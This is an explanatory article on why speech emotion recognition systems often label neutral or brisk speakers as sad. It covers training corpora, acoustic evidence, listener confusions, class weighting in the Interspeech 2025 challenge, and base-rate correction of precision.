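# Misreading Affect in Speech: When Emotion Recognition Hears Sadness in Neutral or Fast Speakers

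## How speech emotion recognition works

Speech emotion recognition software assigns an emotion category or score to a recording of speech. Companies and researchers use it for customer-service calls, mental-health monitoring and voice assistants. One recurring mistake, the neutral-to-sad error, is labeling neutral speech as sad.

Paul, an invented speaker, reads "The meeting has moved to Thursday" into a phone app in his ordinary voice. His voice is low, with a fundamental frequency (F0, the rate at which the vocal folds vibrate, heard as pitch) near 95 Hz. He speaks briskly, his pitch varies little, and he has no particular feelings about the meeting, but the app labels his speech as sad.

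### From recording to label

The software starts by cutting the audio into segments, since one label for a ten-minute call would mean very little. In *The MSP-Podcast Corpus*, Busso, Lotfian and colleagues (2025) describe a collection of more than 400 hours of podcast speech that many systems now train on. They kept segments between 2.75 and 11 seconds because listeners have too little to go on in shorter ones and the emotion may change partway through longer ones. They split long stretches at pauses of at least 0.3 seconds and threw out segments of fewer than five words.

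Paul's sentence has six words, so it passes the word count. But at a brisk pace its eight syllables take about a second and a half, so the corpus builders would have dropped it as too short for a person to judge. An app doesn't have to apply the same rule.

Next the software turns the sound into numbers. Older systems, and some current ones, use hand-made features, which are measurements that engineers chose in advance. The doctoral thesis *Speech Emotion Recognition with ASR Integration* (Li, 2025) describes the usual ones, including F0, energy, jitter (small irregularities in the timing of the vocal folds' vibration), shimmer (small irregularities in its strength) and the harmonics-to-noise ratio, an indicator of hoarseness. The software takes these measurements many times a second and then summarises each over the segment, for example as a mean and a spread. Paul's summary would show a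 low mean F0 and a small F0 spread, but not that he always sounds this way.

Most recent systems instead start from a pre-trained speech model, such as wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT or WavLM. Engineers first train a large network to identify hidden parts of unlabelled speech recordings. Wagner, Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Dawn of the transformer era in speech emotion recognition*, adapted several such models to recognise emotion. Their networks take in the raw sound wave, rescaled to a standard level so that quiet and loud copies of the same clip become the same signal. The large models produce a vector (a list of numbers) with 1,024 entries for roughly every 20 milliseconds of sound, so Paul's second and a half becomes about 75 vectors. None of the 1,024 numbers has a name like "pitch" or "pace", which makes the eventual label harder to explain.

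Paul needs one answer and the system has 75 vectors, so it pools them. Usually it takes the plain average:

h̄ = (h₁ + h₂ + … + h_T) / T

The average doesn't depend on the order of the 75 vectors, so anything a system picks up about the melody of a sentence must already be in the individual vectors. They can contain this information because these networks let each time step draw on all the others before the averaging. Wagner and colleagues compared earlier work and found that averaging followed by a small classifier did as well as anything more elaborate.

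That small classifier does the last step. In the simplest version that Giordano, Giacomelli and colleagues (2026) tested, in *Label Authority in Speech Emotion Recognition*, the 1,024 averaged numbers shrink to 128 and then to seven raw scores, one per emotion. A function called softmax turns raw scores z into probabilities:

p(sad) = e^z(sad) / (the sum of e^z over all the emotions on the list)

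Suppose, with invented numbers, that a four-emotion system gives Paul raw scores of 1.2 for sad, 1.0 for neutral, −0.5 for happy and −1.0 for angry. These convert to probabilities of 47%, 39%, 9% and 5%. The app displays only "sad", so Paul never learns how close neutral came. Because the four probabilities must add up to 100%, the system can't return "can't tell" unless its designers added that option.

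Other systems score speech on scales. Valence is how pleasant or unpleasant an emotion is, and arousal (some papers call it activation) is how activated or calm the speaker sounds. On MSP-Podcast's scales, both run from 1 to 7. Anger combines low valence with high arousal, sadness is low on both, calm combines low arousal with pleasant valence, and neutral speech sits near the middle of the valence scale. If a system scores Paul's arousal at 2.5 and the app converts scores into words, his label depends on valence alone. The app labels him calm or neutral if his valence is 4, but may well label him sad if it is 3.

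### Where the labels come from

The classifier learns to recognize "sad" speech from other recordings that people have labeled. One way to get labeled recordings is to hire actors. For *The Ryerson Audio-Visual Database of Emotional Speech and Song (RAVDESS)*, Livingstone and Russo (2018) recorded 24 professional actors speaking two sentences, "Kids are talking by the door" and "Dogs are sitting by the door", in eight emotional tones. The label for each recording is the emotion the researchers requested.

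Earlier studies had found that viewers and listeners sometimes took neutral performances for mildly negative ones, possibly because performers weren't sure how to act neutral. So Paul's problem already exists in a small way among human judges. To address this, Livingstone and Russo added a "calm" condition beside neutral, as a baseline with a slightly pleasant tone. When raters judged the finished speech clips, they chose the intended emotion 87% of the time for neutral and 61% for sad. The neutral figure is inflated because "calm" also counted as a right answer, and both figures combine sound-only clips with video.

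IEMOCAP, another standard corpus, contains about 12 hours of scripted and improvised conversations, performed in pairs by ten actors. Three raters labeled the emotion they heard in each utterance, and researchers usually reduce these labels to anger, happiness, sadness and neutral.

The speakers in MSP-Podcast were not asked to act out emotions. At least five raters hear each clip, and each picks one main emotion from a list of eight (or "other") and scores valence and arousal. The emotion with the most votes becomes the clip's label, and the scores are averaged. Some emotions are much more common than others, and 48,180 of the 267,905 clips (18%) are labeled "no agreement" because no emotion won the vote.

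Agreement among the raters is 0.41 for the whole corpus, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. For most of the corpus, Busso and colleagues used software to find clips that were likely to be emotional, but they chose the clips for one test portion without that search. Agreement there fell to 0.29, which they attribute to the larger share of neutral speech. Paul's sentence is much closer to that portion than to the rest. The balanced test set used in recent competitions excludes clips labeled "no agreement", so competition scores describe performance on speech that people could agree about.

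Some teams train on the whole vote. *Modeling speech emotion with label variance and analyzing performance across speakers* (2025) uses the share of raters who chose each emotion as its training target. Giordano and colleagues compared the two methods and found that training on the full vote hardly changed which emotion scored highest, but brought the probabilities closer to the actual split among listeners, especially for ambiguous clips. Paul would probably still see the same word on his screen, but the 47% and 39% behind it would be a better guide to how a panel of listeners might divide.

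### Felt, expressed and perceived emotion

Paul objects that he isn't sad, but "emotion" can mean three things here. Felt emotion is what the speaker feels, which others know mainly from the speaker's report. Expressed emotion is what the speaker puts into the voice; in an acted corpus, it is the emotion the actor was trying to portray. Perceived emotion is what listeners hear, and most training labels record this.

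Listeners don't always hear the emotion a speaker intends, even in controlled recordings. Giordano and colleagues studied Emozionalmente, an Italian corpus of 6,902 acted clips, each judged by five listeners. A single listener's answer matched the acted emotion 66.4% of the time, and pooling the five votes raised the match to 79.1%. The pooled vote was correct for 92% of neutral clips but only 67% of fear clips, and the most common confusion was between fear and sadness. Five listeners together therefore rarely mistake neutral speech for anything else, at least when the speakers are acting.

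The gap between perceived and felt emotion is much wider. El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost (2026), in *What You Feel Is Not What They See*, used recordings of people giving unscripted monologues and then rating their own valence and arousal straight afterwards. To compare sets of scores they used the concordance correlation coefficient:

CCC = 2ρσ₁σ₂ / (σ₁² + σ₂² + (μ₁ − μ₂)²)

Here ρ is the ordinary correlation, and σ and μ are the standard deviation and mean of each set. A value of 1 means the two sets are identical, and 0 means no agreement. The last term lowers the result when one set is consistently higher than the other.

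Listeners' scores and speakers' own scores agreed at about 0.30 for valence and −0.04 for arousal, which means they did not agree on arousal. A system trained on podcast listeners' labels inherited this problem. On the monologues, its arousal scores agreed with listeners' scores at 0.48 but with speakers' own scores at only 0.03.

On IEMOCAP the same system did far better, scoring 0.53 for self-reported arousal. But those speakers had rated themselves after watching their own recordings, so they were judging themselves somewhat as an outside observer would.

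What a person talks about also affects how well a system can predict their emotion. El-Tawil and colleagues had a language model rate how personally significant each passage was to its speaker, from 1 to 5. The best predictions of self-reported valence reached 0.8 for the most significant monologues and fell to nearly zero for the least significant. Moving a meeting to Thursday would rate at the bottom of that scale for almost anyone, so a system's guess about how Paul feels while announcing it is very unreliable.

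If five listeners also heard sadness in Paul's clip, the system labeled it as it was trained to, even though Paul is right about how he felt. If they heard him reading out a schedule change in a neutral voice, the system mislabeled neutral speech as sad by the standard it was trained on.

### Counting the errors

Researchers count such errors with a confusion matrix, a table that compares each recording's reference label with the label the system assigned. The invented example below covers 300 clips, 100 for each of three emotions.

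| Reference label | System: neutral | System: sad | System: happy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 60 | 30 | 10 | 100 |
| Sad | 15 | 80 | 5 | 100 |
| Happy | 5 | 10 | 85 | 100 |
| Total | 80 | 120 | 100 | 300 |

Correct answers lie on the diagonal. Paul is one of the 30 in the neutral row and the sad column.

Recall, read along a row, is the share of true cases that the system labeled correctly. It labeled 80 of the 100 sad clips correctly, so its recall for sad is 80%. Its recall for neutral is 60%. Precision, read down a column, is the share of assigned labels that are correct. The system labeled 120 clips "sad" and 80 of those labels were correct, so its precision for sad is 67%.

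This system detects 80% of sad speech, and a vendor could truthfully advertise that figure. But it also labels three in ten neutral speakers as sad, and one in three of its "sad" labels is wrong. Precision, the share of "sad" labels that are correct, also depends on the mix of clips, and few real settings have equal numbers of neutral and sad speakers.

Papers often compress the table into a single figure. Unweighted average recall is the mean of the recalls, here 75%. The F1 score combines precision and recall for one emotion:

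F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The F1 score for "sad" in the table is 0.73, and macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for all the emotions. The best of the three baseline systems that Busso and colleagues published with their corpus reached a macro-F1 of 0.36 on the balanced test set of eight emotions, where random guessing would score about 0.13. Neither F1 nor macro-F1 shows which emotions a system confuses. Two systems with the same macro-F1 can differ greatly in how often they call neutral speakers sad, and the full table is needed to see that difference.

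### Systems in use in 2026

*Toward Fair Speech Technologies* (Lin, Tsai and colleagues, 2026), a survey of bias in speech AI, covers both main kinds of system that could have labelled Paul. One is the dedicated classifier described above, usually a pre-trained speech model with a small classifier on top and a fixed list of emotions or scales. Many of these now combine several models. Dutta's thesis, *Acoustic and Semantic Modeling of Emotion in Spoken Language* (2026), describes a competition entry that combines five: two that use the audio, two that use an automatic transcript, and one that uses both.

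The other kind is the speech language model, a language model that takes audio as input. A user plays it a clip, asks how the speaker feels and gets an answer in ordinary words, often with reasons. In an example from Dutta, six annotators all heard fear in a clip, but Gemini 3, a Google model that can take in speech, labelled it happy with its extended reasoning switched on, and gave an incorrect explanation to match. One clip chosen to illustrate a failure can't show how often such failures happen, but it does show that a fluent explanation is poor evidence that the label is right.

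Free-form answers are harder to score than fixed labels. To fill in a confusion matrix for a speech language model, researchers have to either list the allowed emotions in the prompt or sort the model's answers into categories afterwards. If the model describes a speaker as "subdued", somebody has to decide whether that counts as neutral or sad.

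## Why neutral and sad speech sound alike

Sad and neutral speech can sound alike because both tend to be low-pitched and quiet, with little variation in pitch. How much they overlap depends on which features researchers measure, whose recordings they use and who is listening.

### The acoustic profile of sadness

Most descriptions of how sadness sounds go back to two works. *Acoustic Profiles in Vocal Emotion Expression* (Banse and Scherer, 1996) measured actors' portrayals of emotions, and *Communication of Emotions in Vocal Expression and Music Performance* (Juslin and Laukka, 2003) reviewed 104 studies of emotional speech. In this literature, the typical sad voice has a low F0, a narrow pitch range, low intensity (the physical measure behind loudness), a slow rate and a soft quality, with little energy in the higher frequencies that make a voice sound sharp.

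An ordinary calm voice has most of these features too. Someone reading out a schedule change has no reason to speak loudly or vary their pitch much. Paul has the low pitch and narrow range, and probably the low intensity and soft quality. The only feature he clearly lacks is the slow rate.

The resemblance has a physical cause. Juslin and Laukka follow the Victorian philosopher Herbert Spencer, who held that feelings stimulate the muscles, which then shape the voice. Anger tenses the larynx and drives more breath past the vocal folds, so pitch and loudness rise. Quiet sadness and the absence of strong feelings both involve little of this extra effort.

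In the profile, sad speech is low and quiet compared with angry, fearful and joyful speech. But many of the 104 studies recorded several emotions and no neutral speech, so they can't show whether sad voices are lower than neutral ones.

### Pitch in Chinese, German and English

In *Speech Emotion Recognition Across Languages*, Geng, Han and colleagues (2026) measured angry, happy, neutral and sad recordings from three existing collections: Mandarin Chinese from ten speakers, German from one professional male actor, and English from the ten actors of IEMOCAP.

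They converted F0 to semitones, the steps between neighboring piano keys, twelve of which double the frequency. Then they fitted a mixed-effects model, a regression that estimates the effect of each emotion while letting whole groups of recordings sit higher or lower:

F0 = b₀ + b(emotion) + u(gender) + u(language) + e

Here b₀ is the neutral level and b(emotion) is the shift that anger, happiness or sadness adds to it. The two u terms are the shifts for the speaker's gender and language, and e is whatever remains. The estimated shifts from neutral, in semitones, were:

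| Measure | Angry | Happy | Sad | p-value for sad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean F0 | +4.81 | +4.55 | +0.39 | 0.485 |
| Lowest F0 | +4.64 | +4.15 | +1.23 | 0.203 |
| Highest F0 | +3.46 | +3.74 | −1.57 | 0.059 |

The p-value is the probability of a gap at least as large as the one observed if sad and neutral speech did not differ. At the usual threshold of 0.05, sad speech did not differ significantly from neutral speech on any of the three measures, while angry and happy speech did on all of them.

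The mean shifts would raise Paul's voice from about 95 Hz when neutral to about 125 Hz when angry, 124 Hz when happy, and 97 Hz when sad. The sad average is well within the range that his voice might cover from one neutral sentence to the next.

Sad and neutral speech may still differ in pitch, despite the p-value of 0.485. The standard error of the sad estimate is 0.55 semitones, so the data are compatible with sad speech anywhere from about 0.7 semitones lower than neutral to 1.5 semitones higher. Both ends of that range are far from the shifts for anger and happiness.

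The emotion with the lowest average pitch also varied by language. Sad speech was lowest in the German and English recordings, as the classic profile predicts, but neutral speech was lowest in the Chinese recordings. A rule such as "unusually low means sad" would have mislabeled neutral speech as sad there, which is the same error that hurts Paul.

Language and gender together accounted for 86% of the variance in mean F0 in this model, and nearly all of that was gender. The variance estimates were 46.16 for gender, 2.53 for language and 7.91 for the remainder. Emotion explained only about 8% of the total variation. Mean pitch therefore mostly indicates whether the speaker is a man or a woman, and a system that has never heard a speaker before can't tell from mean pitch alone whether his voice is naturally low or has dropped.

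The separate tests for each language support the same conclusion. Emotion had a very clear effect on mean pitch in German (F = 111), a modest effect in Chinese (F = 6.4) and no detectable effect in English (F = 1.4). The F statistic compares the differences between emotions with the variation within each one. The German recordings all come from one man, so differences between speakers could not obscure the effect. The Chinese and English collections include both men and women, and these tests did not adjust for sex.

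The evidence for the rest of the profile was mixed. Sad speech had a slightly higher floor and a slightly lower ceiling than neutral speech, which hints at the expected narrow range, but neither difference was reliable. When Geng and colleagues asked listeners to mark the part of each German clip that sounded saddest, the chosen parts had a wide range, with high peaks and low troughs. Variation in loudness within a sentence did not differ reliably between emotions in any language. Only timing separated sad from neutral speech. Sad speakers took about 45 milliseconds longer per syllable or word, mostly because of the Chinese recordings.

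Loudness itself is a weaker cue for software than for people, since networks like those of Wagner and colleagues work on rescaled audio.

These results are limited because performers acted out the emotions and one actor provided all the German speech. The model also has no term for the individual speaker and estimates the spread between genders from only two groups, so the 86% is a rough figure. The study doesn't support treating low average pitch as a dependable sign of sadness, though it also doesn't show that sad and neutral voices never differ in pitch.

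### Why low arousal is easier to detect than negative valence

Pitch changed a lot with arousal but barely changed when only valence differed. Anger and happiness have opposite valence, yet their average pitch differed by only about a quarter of a semitone. Sadness and neutral speech also differ in valence, and their average pitch differed by 0.39 semitones.

Researchers have generally found arousal much easier to measure from the voice than valence, which is how pleasant or unpleasant an emotion is. Arousal changes how hard a person breathes and how tense the vocal folds are, and it shifts pitch, pitch movement and loudness in a consistent direction. Listeners may judge valence from subtler features of voice quality, the words or the situation, but the mean and spread of F0 carry little information about it.

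Software shows the same weakness. Neumann and Vu (2017), in *Attentive Convolutional Neural Network based Speech Emotion Recognition*, trained a network on IEMOCAP that labeled 49% of angry clips from the improvised scenes as happy. They attributed this to anger and happiness both being high in arousal, while valence is harder to predict. The network did best on sad clips, recognizing 73% of them, but often confused neutral clips with other emotions. Neumann and Vu suggest this is because neutral speech lies in the center of the valence-arousal space, with the other emotions around it.

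Sad is the only low-arousal label in a standard list of four emotions (angry, happy, neutral and sad). Angry and happy are both high-arousal, so a system has to choose between them when a speaker sounds aroused. If a speaker sounds even a little less aroused than the average neutral clip, the nearest alternative to "neutral" is "sad", whether his mood is positive or negative, because the list has no label for "relaxed", "tired" or "bored".

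Arousal does not always separate sadness from neutral speech. *MES-P* (Xiao, Chen and colleagues, 2018) describes a Mandarin collection in which 16 students read 16 sentences in seven ways: neutral, and moderate and intense versions of joy, anger and sadness. Seven raters placed every clip on a valence-arousal map with neutral at the center. Moderate sadness was slightly below neutral in arousal. Intense sadness had about the same arousal as neutral, with clips spread widely above and below it, and differed from neutral mainly in valence. A system that measured arousal perfectly but valence badly could still confuse intense sadness with neutral speech.

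### When human listeners make the same mistake

The 2026 paper reuses the listening tests and model results that Han, Geng and colleagues published in *Cross-Lingual Speech Emotion Recognition* (2024), so the two papers are not independent evidence. Six native German speakers and six native Chinese speakers listened to clips from the three collections and labeled each one angry, happy, neutral or sad. Neither group knew the other's language, but both knew English well. Each language had 12 clips per emotion.

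The systems were wav2vec 2.0 models, one pre-trained on German speech and one on Chinese. Han and colleagues trained each to recognize emotion, using equal numbers of clips for the four labels. They tested both systems on German and Chinese, then retrained them on English before testing them on the English clips. The table shows how often each group or system confused neutral with sad, in either direction.

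| Clips | Who or what labeled them | Neutral labeled sad | Sad labeled neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | German listeners | 17% | 4% |
| German | Chinese listeners | 4% | 15% |
| German | System trained on German | 7% | 0% |
| German | System trained on Chinese | 5% | 0% |
| Chinese | Chinese listeners | 4% | 18% |
| Chinese | German listeners | 18% | 6% |
| Chinese | System trained on Chinese | 0% | 3% |
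| Chinese | System trained on German | 23% | 30% |
| English | German listeners | 13% | 10% |
| English | Chinese listeners | 10% | 15% |
| English | German system, retrained on English | 3% | 25% |
| English | Chinese system, retrained on English | 0% | 2% |

Native German listeners heard sadness in 17% of the neutral German clips, more than twice the rate of the system trained on German. So people also mistake neutral speech for sad speech, even in their own language and in clean studio recordings.

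The listener seems to matter as much as the recording. Chinese listeners who knew no German heard sadness in only 4% of those same German clips. German listeners heard sadness in 18% of the neutral Chinese clips, and Chinese listeners in 4%. Each group responded in much the same way to both languages. The Germans readily chose "sad", while the Chinese listeners were more likely to label sad speech neutral. This looks more like a difference in the two groups' thresholds for using the word "sad" than a failure to understand a foreign voice.

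The sample is small, though, with six listeners judging 12 neutral clips each. That makes 72 judgments, and 17% of 72 is about 12, so one German listener who heard sadness in every neutral clip could have produced the entire figure. The test shows that human listeners make this error, but it can't establish how common the error is among German speakers.

Older studies report widely varying rates of confusion between neutral and sad speech. In *Emotional State Categorization from Speech*, Shaukat and Chen (2010) compared a classifier with earlier listening tests on two collections of acted speech. For one of these, the Danish Emotional Speech corpus (DES), four actors recorded words, sentences and short passages with emotionally neutral wording. The differences they list between machine and human rates imply that the 20 Danish listeners heard 32% of neutral recordings as sad and 13% of sad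 recordings as neutral. The simplest version of the classifier made each mistake 27% of the time.

In the other collection, which is in Serbian, people judged neutral speech to be sad just under 3% of the time by the same calculation, and the classifier made the same error about 2% of the time. Six actors made those recordings and 30 people judged them. The Mandarin raters in Xiao and colleagues placed fewer than 1% of neutral clips nearest to either kind of sadness.

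Listeners hear neutral speech as sad from under 1% to 32% of the time, and much of the difference may come from the performers. The labels in these collections record what the actor intended, so a "neutral" performance that a third of listeners hear as sad may have come out sad. The Danish results support this suspicion, since neutral and sad were much closer together for some voices than for others. When Shaukat and Chen trained and tested their classifier on one actor at a time, it labeled seven of the 13 neutral recordings as sad for each of two actors and none for the other two.

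Shaukat and Chen's classifier first sorted recordings into active and passive, then identified particular emotions within each group. Neutral is in theory neither active nor passive, but they grouped it with sadness under passive because human listeners so often confused the two.

### Errors that listeners do not share

In the Mandarin collection, by contrast, software had much more trouble recognizing neutral speech than people did. Raters recognized 96% of the neutral clips. Xiao and colleagues trained a classifier on 6,372 hand-designed acoustic measurements and tested it on speakers who were not in the training data. Choosing among all seven states, it recognized only about 33% of the neutral clips and often confused neutral with moderate sadness.

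Since listeners could tell these recordings apart, the sound must have contained enough information, and the errors came from the classifier or its measurements. The classifier was a simple baseline even for 2018, so the size of the gap is weak evidence about current systems. The raters also had an advantage, because they heard 336 clips from every speaker and had many chances to learn how each one normally sounds, while the classifier had no such reference for the speaker it was tested on.

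A change of language can cause a similar gap. In tests by Han and colleagues, the system pre-trained and trained on German reached 98.9% accuracy on German clips, but its best version reached only 58.5% on Chinese clips, where chance is 25%. The Chinese system fell from 93.9% on Chinese to 70.7% on German. People lost much less accuracy. German listeners went from 91.7% on German to 82.6% on Chinese, and Chinese listeners from 79.5% on Chinese to 73.3% on German.

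The German system recognized only 38% of the neutral Chinese clips. It labeled another 38% happy and 23% sad, so its errors on neutral speech were not specific to sadness. Han and colleagues suggest that the networks encode words and meaning along with sound, which makes their emotion judgments depend on the language.

But the experiment changed the speakers as well as the language. All the German training clips came from one man, while the Chinese test clips came from five men and five women. The near-perfect German score is also hard to interpret, because the test clips came from the same actor whose neutral voice the system had learned in training. Training on the new language restored most of the lost performance. The German model reached 87.5% on Chinese after training on Chinese clips, and the Chinese model reached 98.9% on German after training on German ones.

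Comparing human and machine rates on the same clips puts a limit on how much of the error they can share. Suppose a system labels a share m of neutral clips sad, and a typical listener hears sadness in a share h of them. The two can agree on at most the smaller of those shares, so:

error that the listener does not share ≥ m − h

For the German system on Chinese clips, m is 23%, and h for native Chinese listeners is 4%. At least 19 of those 23 percentage points are therefore mistakes that a typical native listener wouldn't have made. This minimum depends heavily on which listeners are the standard. It drops to 5 points if the standard is the German listeners, who heard sadness in 18% of the same clips.

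For the Danish recordings the minimum is zero, because listeners made the mistake more often than the classifier did. The listeners and the classifier may still have made it on different recordings. Shaukat and Chen had only summary figures for the listeners, so checking this would require clip-by-clip results for both.

Better acoustic analysis or more suitable training speech can reduce the mistakes that only software makes, but may not remove those that listeners also make, because most training labels record what listeners heard. A system that copied the six German listeners perfectly would still label about one in six of those neutral German clips as sad.

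## How training data and base rates produce false sad labels

How readily a system labels speech "sad" depends partly on the mix of clips in its training data. The share of those labels that are correct depends on how common sadness is where the system is used. The 2025 Interspeech challenge is a good example of the effect of training data, because many teams trained on the same clips and published their methods.

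*The Interspeech 2025 Challenge on Speech Emotion Recognition in Naturalistic Conditions* (Naini, Goncalves and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest in which teams trained systems on clips from MSP-Podcast, then labeled a hidden test set whose speakers did not appear in the training data. In the category task, which drew 166 entries, systems had to assign each clip one of eight emotions.

### Uneven training and even testing

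Feng, Lertpetchpun and colleagues (2025), in *Developing a Top-tier Framework in Naturalistic Conditions Challenge for Categorized Emotion Prediction*, list the clips that teams received. These are the counts for five of the eight emotions and for clips on which the raters did not agree:

| Label | Training clips | Test clips |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 29,243 | 400 |
| Happy | 16,717 | 400 |
| Angry | 6,731 | 400 |
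| Sad | 6,306 | 400 |
| Fear | 1,120 | 400 |
| No agreement | 15,932 | 0 |

Neutral clips outnumbered sad ones by 4.6 to 1 in training, but the test set had equal numbers of each. The organizers ranked entries by macro-F1, so neutral speech counted for one-eighth of the score.

A network trained on this data without adjustment learns that "neutral" is usually a good guess, so it tends to mistake sad speech for neutral. Some speech language models tend to make the same mistake without any training on these labels. *OmniVox* (2025) reports that one such model labeled 25% of sad clips as neutral on IEMOCAP and 64% on MELD, a collection of television dialogue. These errors lower macro-F1, so the challenge teams adjusted their systems to predict "neutral" less often.

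### What class weights do to neutral speech

The usual method is to change the loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce. The standard loss for one clip is −log p, where p is the probability that the network gave to the correct label. Class weighting multiplies this by a weight for the clip's emotion. Dutta, Balaji and colleagues (2025), in *ABHINAYA*, give the common form:

w(c) = N / (C × N(c))

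N is the number of training clips, C the number of emotions and N(c) the number of clips with emotion c. With the challenge's clip counts, the weight is about 0.29 for neutral, 1.33 for sad and 7.5 for fear. A mistake on a sad clip therefore counts 4.6 times as much in training as the same mistake on a neutral clip.

Suppose 80% of the training clips that sound like Paul's are labeled neutral and 20% are labeled sad. A network that fits the data without weights will give him an 80% probability of neutral. With weights, the scores are 0.8 × 0.29 = 0.23 for neutral and 0.2 × 1.33 = 0.27 for sad, which gives him a 54% probability of sad. If neutral and sad are the only candidates, the network's label switches to "sad" once more than 18% of similar-sounding clips are labeled sad.

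Feng and colleagues applied weights of this kind to the raters' votes. If four of five raters hear a clip as neutral and one hears it as sad, a sad-to-neutral weight ratio of 4.6 gives the single sad vote more influence on training than the four neutral votes combined. This weighting makes sense if the model will be tested on as many sad clips as neutral ones.

Balanced sampling has a similar effect, but it leaves the loss unchanged and shows the network equal numbers of clips from each emotion. Because there are only 1,120 fear clips, a balanced set can include fewer than 4% of the neutral clips at a time. *MEDUSA* (Chatzichristodoulou, Kosmopoulou and colleagues, 2025) describes the winning entry, which drew a new balanced set for each pass through the data. *Explainable speech emotion recognition through attentive pooling* (2025) took a milder approach, capping the largest classes at eight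 times the smallest. That cap still leaves 8,960 neutral clips and 6,306 sad ones, a ratio of 1.4 to 1.

Focal loss multiplies each clip's loss by (1 − p)^γ, where p is the probability the network gives the correct label and γ is often 2. With γ = 2, a clip counts for 1% of its normal loss when p is 90%, and 36% when p is 40%. Training therefore concentrates on the clips the network classifies poorly, whatever their emotion.

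In *1st Place Solution to Odyssey Emotion Recognition Challenge Task1*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested the two kinds of loss with and without class weights for the previous year's contest, which also used MSP-Podcast. They measured accuracy and the average recall across the eight emotions on development data in which 37% of the clips were neutral.

| Loss | Class weights | Accuracy | Average recall |
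|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | No | 51.1% | 32.6% |
| Standard | Yes | 44.0% | 36.0% |
| Focal | No | 51.9% | 32.9% |
| Focal | Yes | 45.7% | 35.6% |

Focal loss alone changed little. Class weights raised average recall by about three points and lowered accuracy by six or seven, because the systems recognized rare emotions more often and common ones less often. Neutral was the most common emotion, so it probably accounted for much of the drop in accuracy, but these totals don't show how much came from neutral and how much from happiness, the next most common.

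Tzeng, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons Learnt*, ran a similar comparison on 24,117 clips unevenly distributed across classes. Focal loss and class weighting both reached a macro-F1 of 0.338, but accuracy was 59% with focal loss and 49% with class weighting. Balanced sampling did worse, with a macro-F1 of 0.321 and 45% accuracy. A leaderboard based on macro-F1 would rank the focal and class-weighted systems equally, although the class-weighted one mislabeled about 2,500 more clips.

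### Results from the challenge

The MEDUSA system combined 14 models and won with a macro-F1 of 0.432, against 0.329 for the organizers' baseline. Dutta and colleagues scored 0.418 with five models, and 0.440 after finishing training one of them past the deadline. *Improving Speech Emotion Recognition Through Cross Modal Attention Alignment and Balanced Stacking* (Ueda, Lima and colleagues, 2025) reached 0.409, and *Enhancing Speech Emotion Recognition with Graph-Based Multimodal Fusion and Prosodic Features* (Ferreira, Gris and colleagues, 2025) reached 0.398.

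These numbers depend heavily on the mix of clips. Ueda and colleagues retrained the baseline and measured 52% accuracy on the uneven development data but 32% on the balanced test set.

Dutta and colleagues also published F1 scores for each emotion, using a balanced set with 326 clips per emotion. In the table, SALMONN is a speech language model, and LLaMA is a language model that received only automatic transcripts.

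| Model | Input | F1 for neutral | F1 for sad |
|---|---|---|---|
| WavLM | Speech | 0.33 | 0.51 |
| SALMONN, larger version | Speech | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| LLaMA, large, not trained for the task | Transcript | 0.31 | 0.41 |
| LLaMA, small, trained | Transcript | 0.20 | 0.47 |
| SALMONN, smaller version | Both | 0.16 | 0.47 |
| Vote of all five | Both | 0.40 | 0.56 |

Every model did worse on neutral clips than on sad ones, although neutral was by far the most common emotion in training. Dutta and colleagues give no confusion matrix, so their results don't show how many neutral clips the models labeled "sad".

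The two models with the lowest neutral scores both trained with vector scaling, which adds the logarithm of each emotion's share of the training data to its raw score during training. This alone removes most of the network's tendency to favor neutral, but Dutta and colleagues used class weights as well. A system that drops the added term when it labels new clips, as is usual with this method, penalizes neutral twice. That may be why both models recognized neutral worse than any other emotion, though both also relied heavily on transcripts.

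### The same system on everyday speech

Suppose a system labels 10% of neutral clips and 70% of sad clips as sad. The 10% is invented but not extreme, since the systems Han and colleagues tested labeled 0% to 23% of neutral clips as sad. The table compares a balanced test with 1,000 everyday clips, most of them neutral.

| | Balanced test | Everyday speech |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral clips | 400 | 900 |
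| Sad clips | 400 | 30 |
| Other clips, never labeled sad | 0 | 70 |
| Neutral clips labeled sad | 40 | 90 |
| Sad clips labeled sad | 280 | 21 |
| Correct "sad" labels | 280 of 320 (87.5%) | 21 of 111 (19%) |

The system handles each kind of clip exactly as before, yet its precision for "sad" falls from 87.5% to 19%. Four out of five people whom it calls sad are speaking neutrally. In general:

precision = r × π(sad) / (r × π(sad) + f × π(neutral))

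In this formula, r is the recall for sad, f is the share of neutral clips labeled sad, and π is the base rate, or how common each emotion is in the speech the system processes. At these everyday rates, f would have to fall to 2.3% for half of the "sad" labels to be correct.

The 900 neutral clips are an assumption, and the real share varies by setting. But 44% of the challenge's training clips with an emotion label were neutral, even though the corpus builders searched for emotional speech, so the share in routine conversation is probably a good deal higher.

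### Correcting for the base rate

A system's probabilities already include the base rates of its training data. By Bayes' rule, the probability of emotion y given a recording x is proportional to p(x|y), which measures how typical the recording is of that emotion, multiplied by π(y), how common the emotion was in training. To use the system where the rates are π′, a designer divides by the old rates and multiplies by the new ones:

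p′(y|x) ∝ p(y|x) × π′(y) / π(y)

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", so the last step is to rescale the results until they add up to 1.

If a system trained on balanced data gives a clip 0.6 for sad and 0.4 for neutral, the equal training rates cancel out, and each score can be multiplied by its everyday rate above. Sad becomes 0.6 × 0.03 = 0.018 and neutral becomes 0.4 × 0.90 = 0.36, so the probability of sad is 0.018 / 0.378, or about 5%. The same correction would change Paul's invented scores of 47% for sad and 39% for neutral to about 4% and 95%, if the remaining everyday clips were split evenly between happy and angry. The app would then label him neutral.

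The correction also makes the app miss some sad speakers. At these rates, the app labels a speaker sad only if the score for sad is at least 30 times the score for neutral, or about 97% to 3%. If a sad speaker scores 90% for sad and 10% for neutral, the correction lowers her sad score to 23%, and the app labels her neutral. A designer who cares more about missing sad people than about mislabeling neutral ones might show the 23% or set a lower threshold.

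The correction depends on knowing the new base rates. On a bereavement helpline where 40% of clips are sad and 50% are neutral, the same scores of 0.6 for sad and 0.4 for neutral would give about a 55% probability of sadness, compared with 5% in everyday speech. A company that sells one product for both uses needs a different setting for each.

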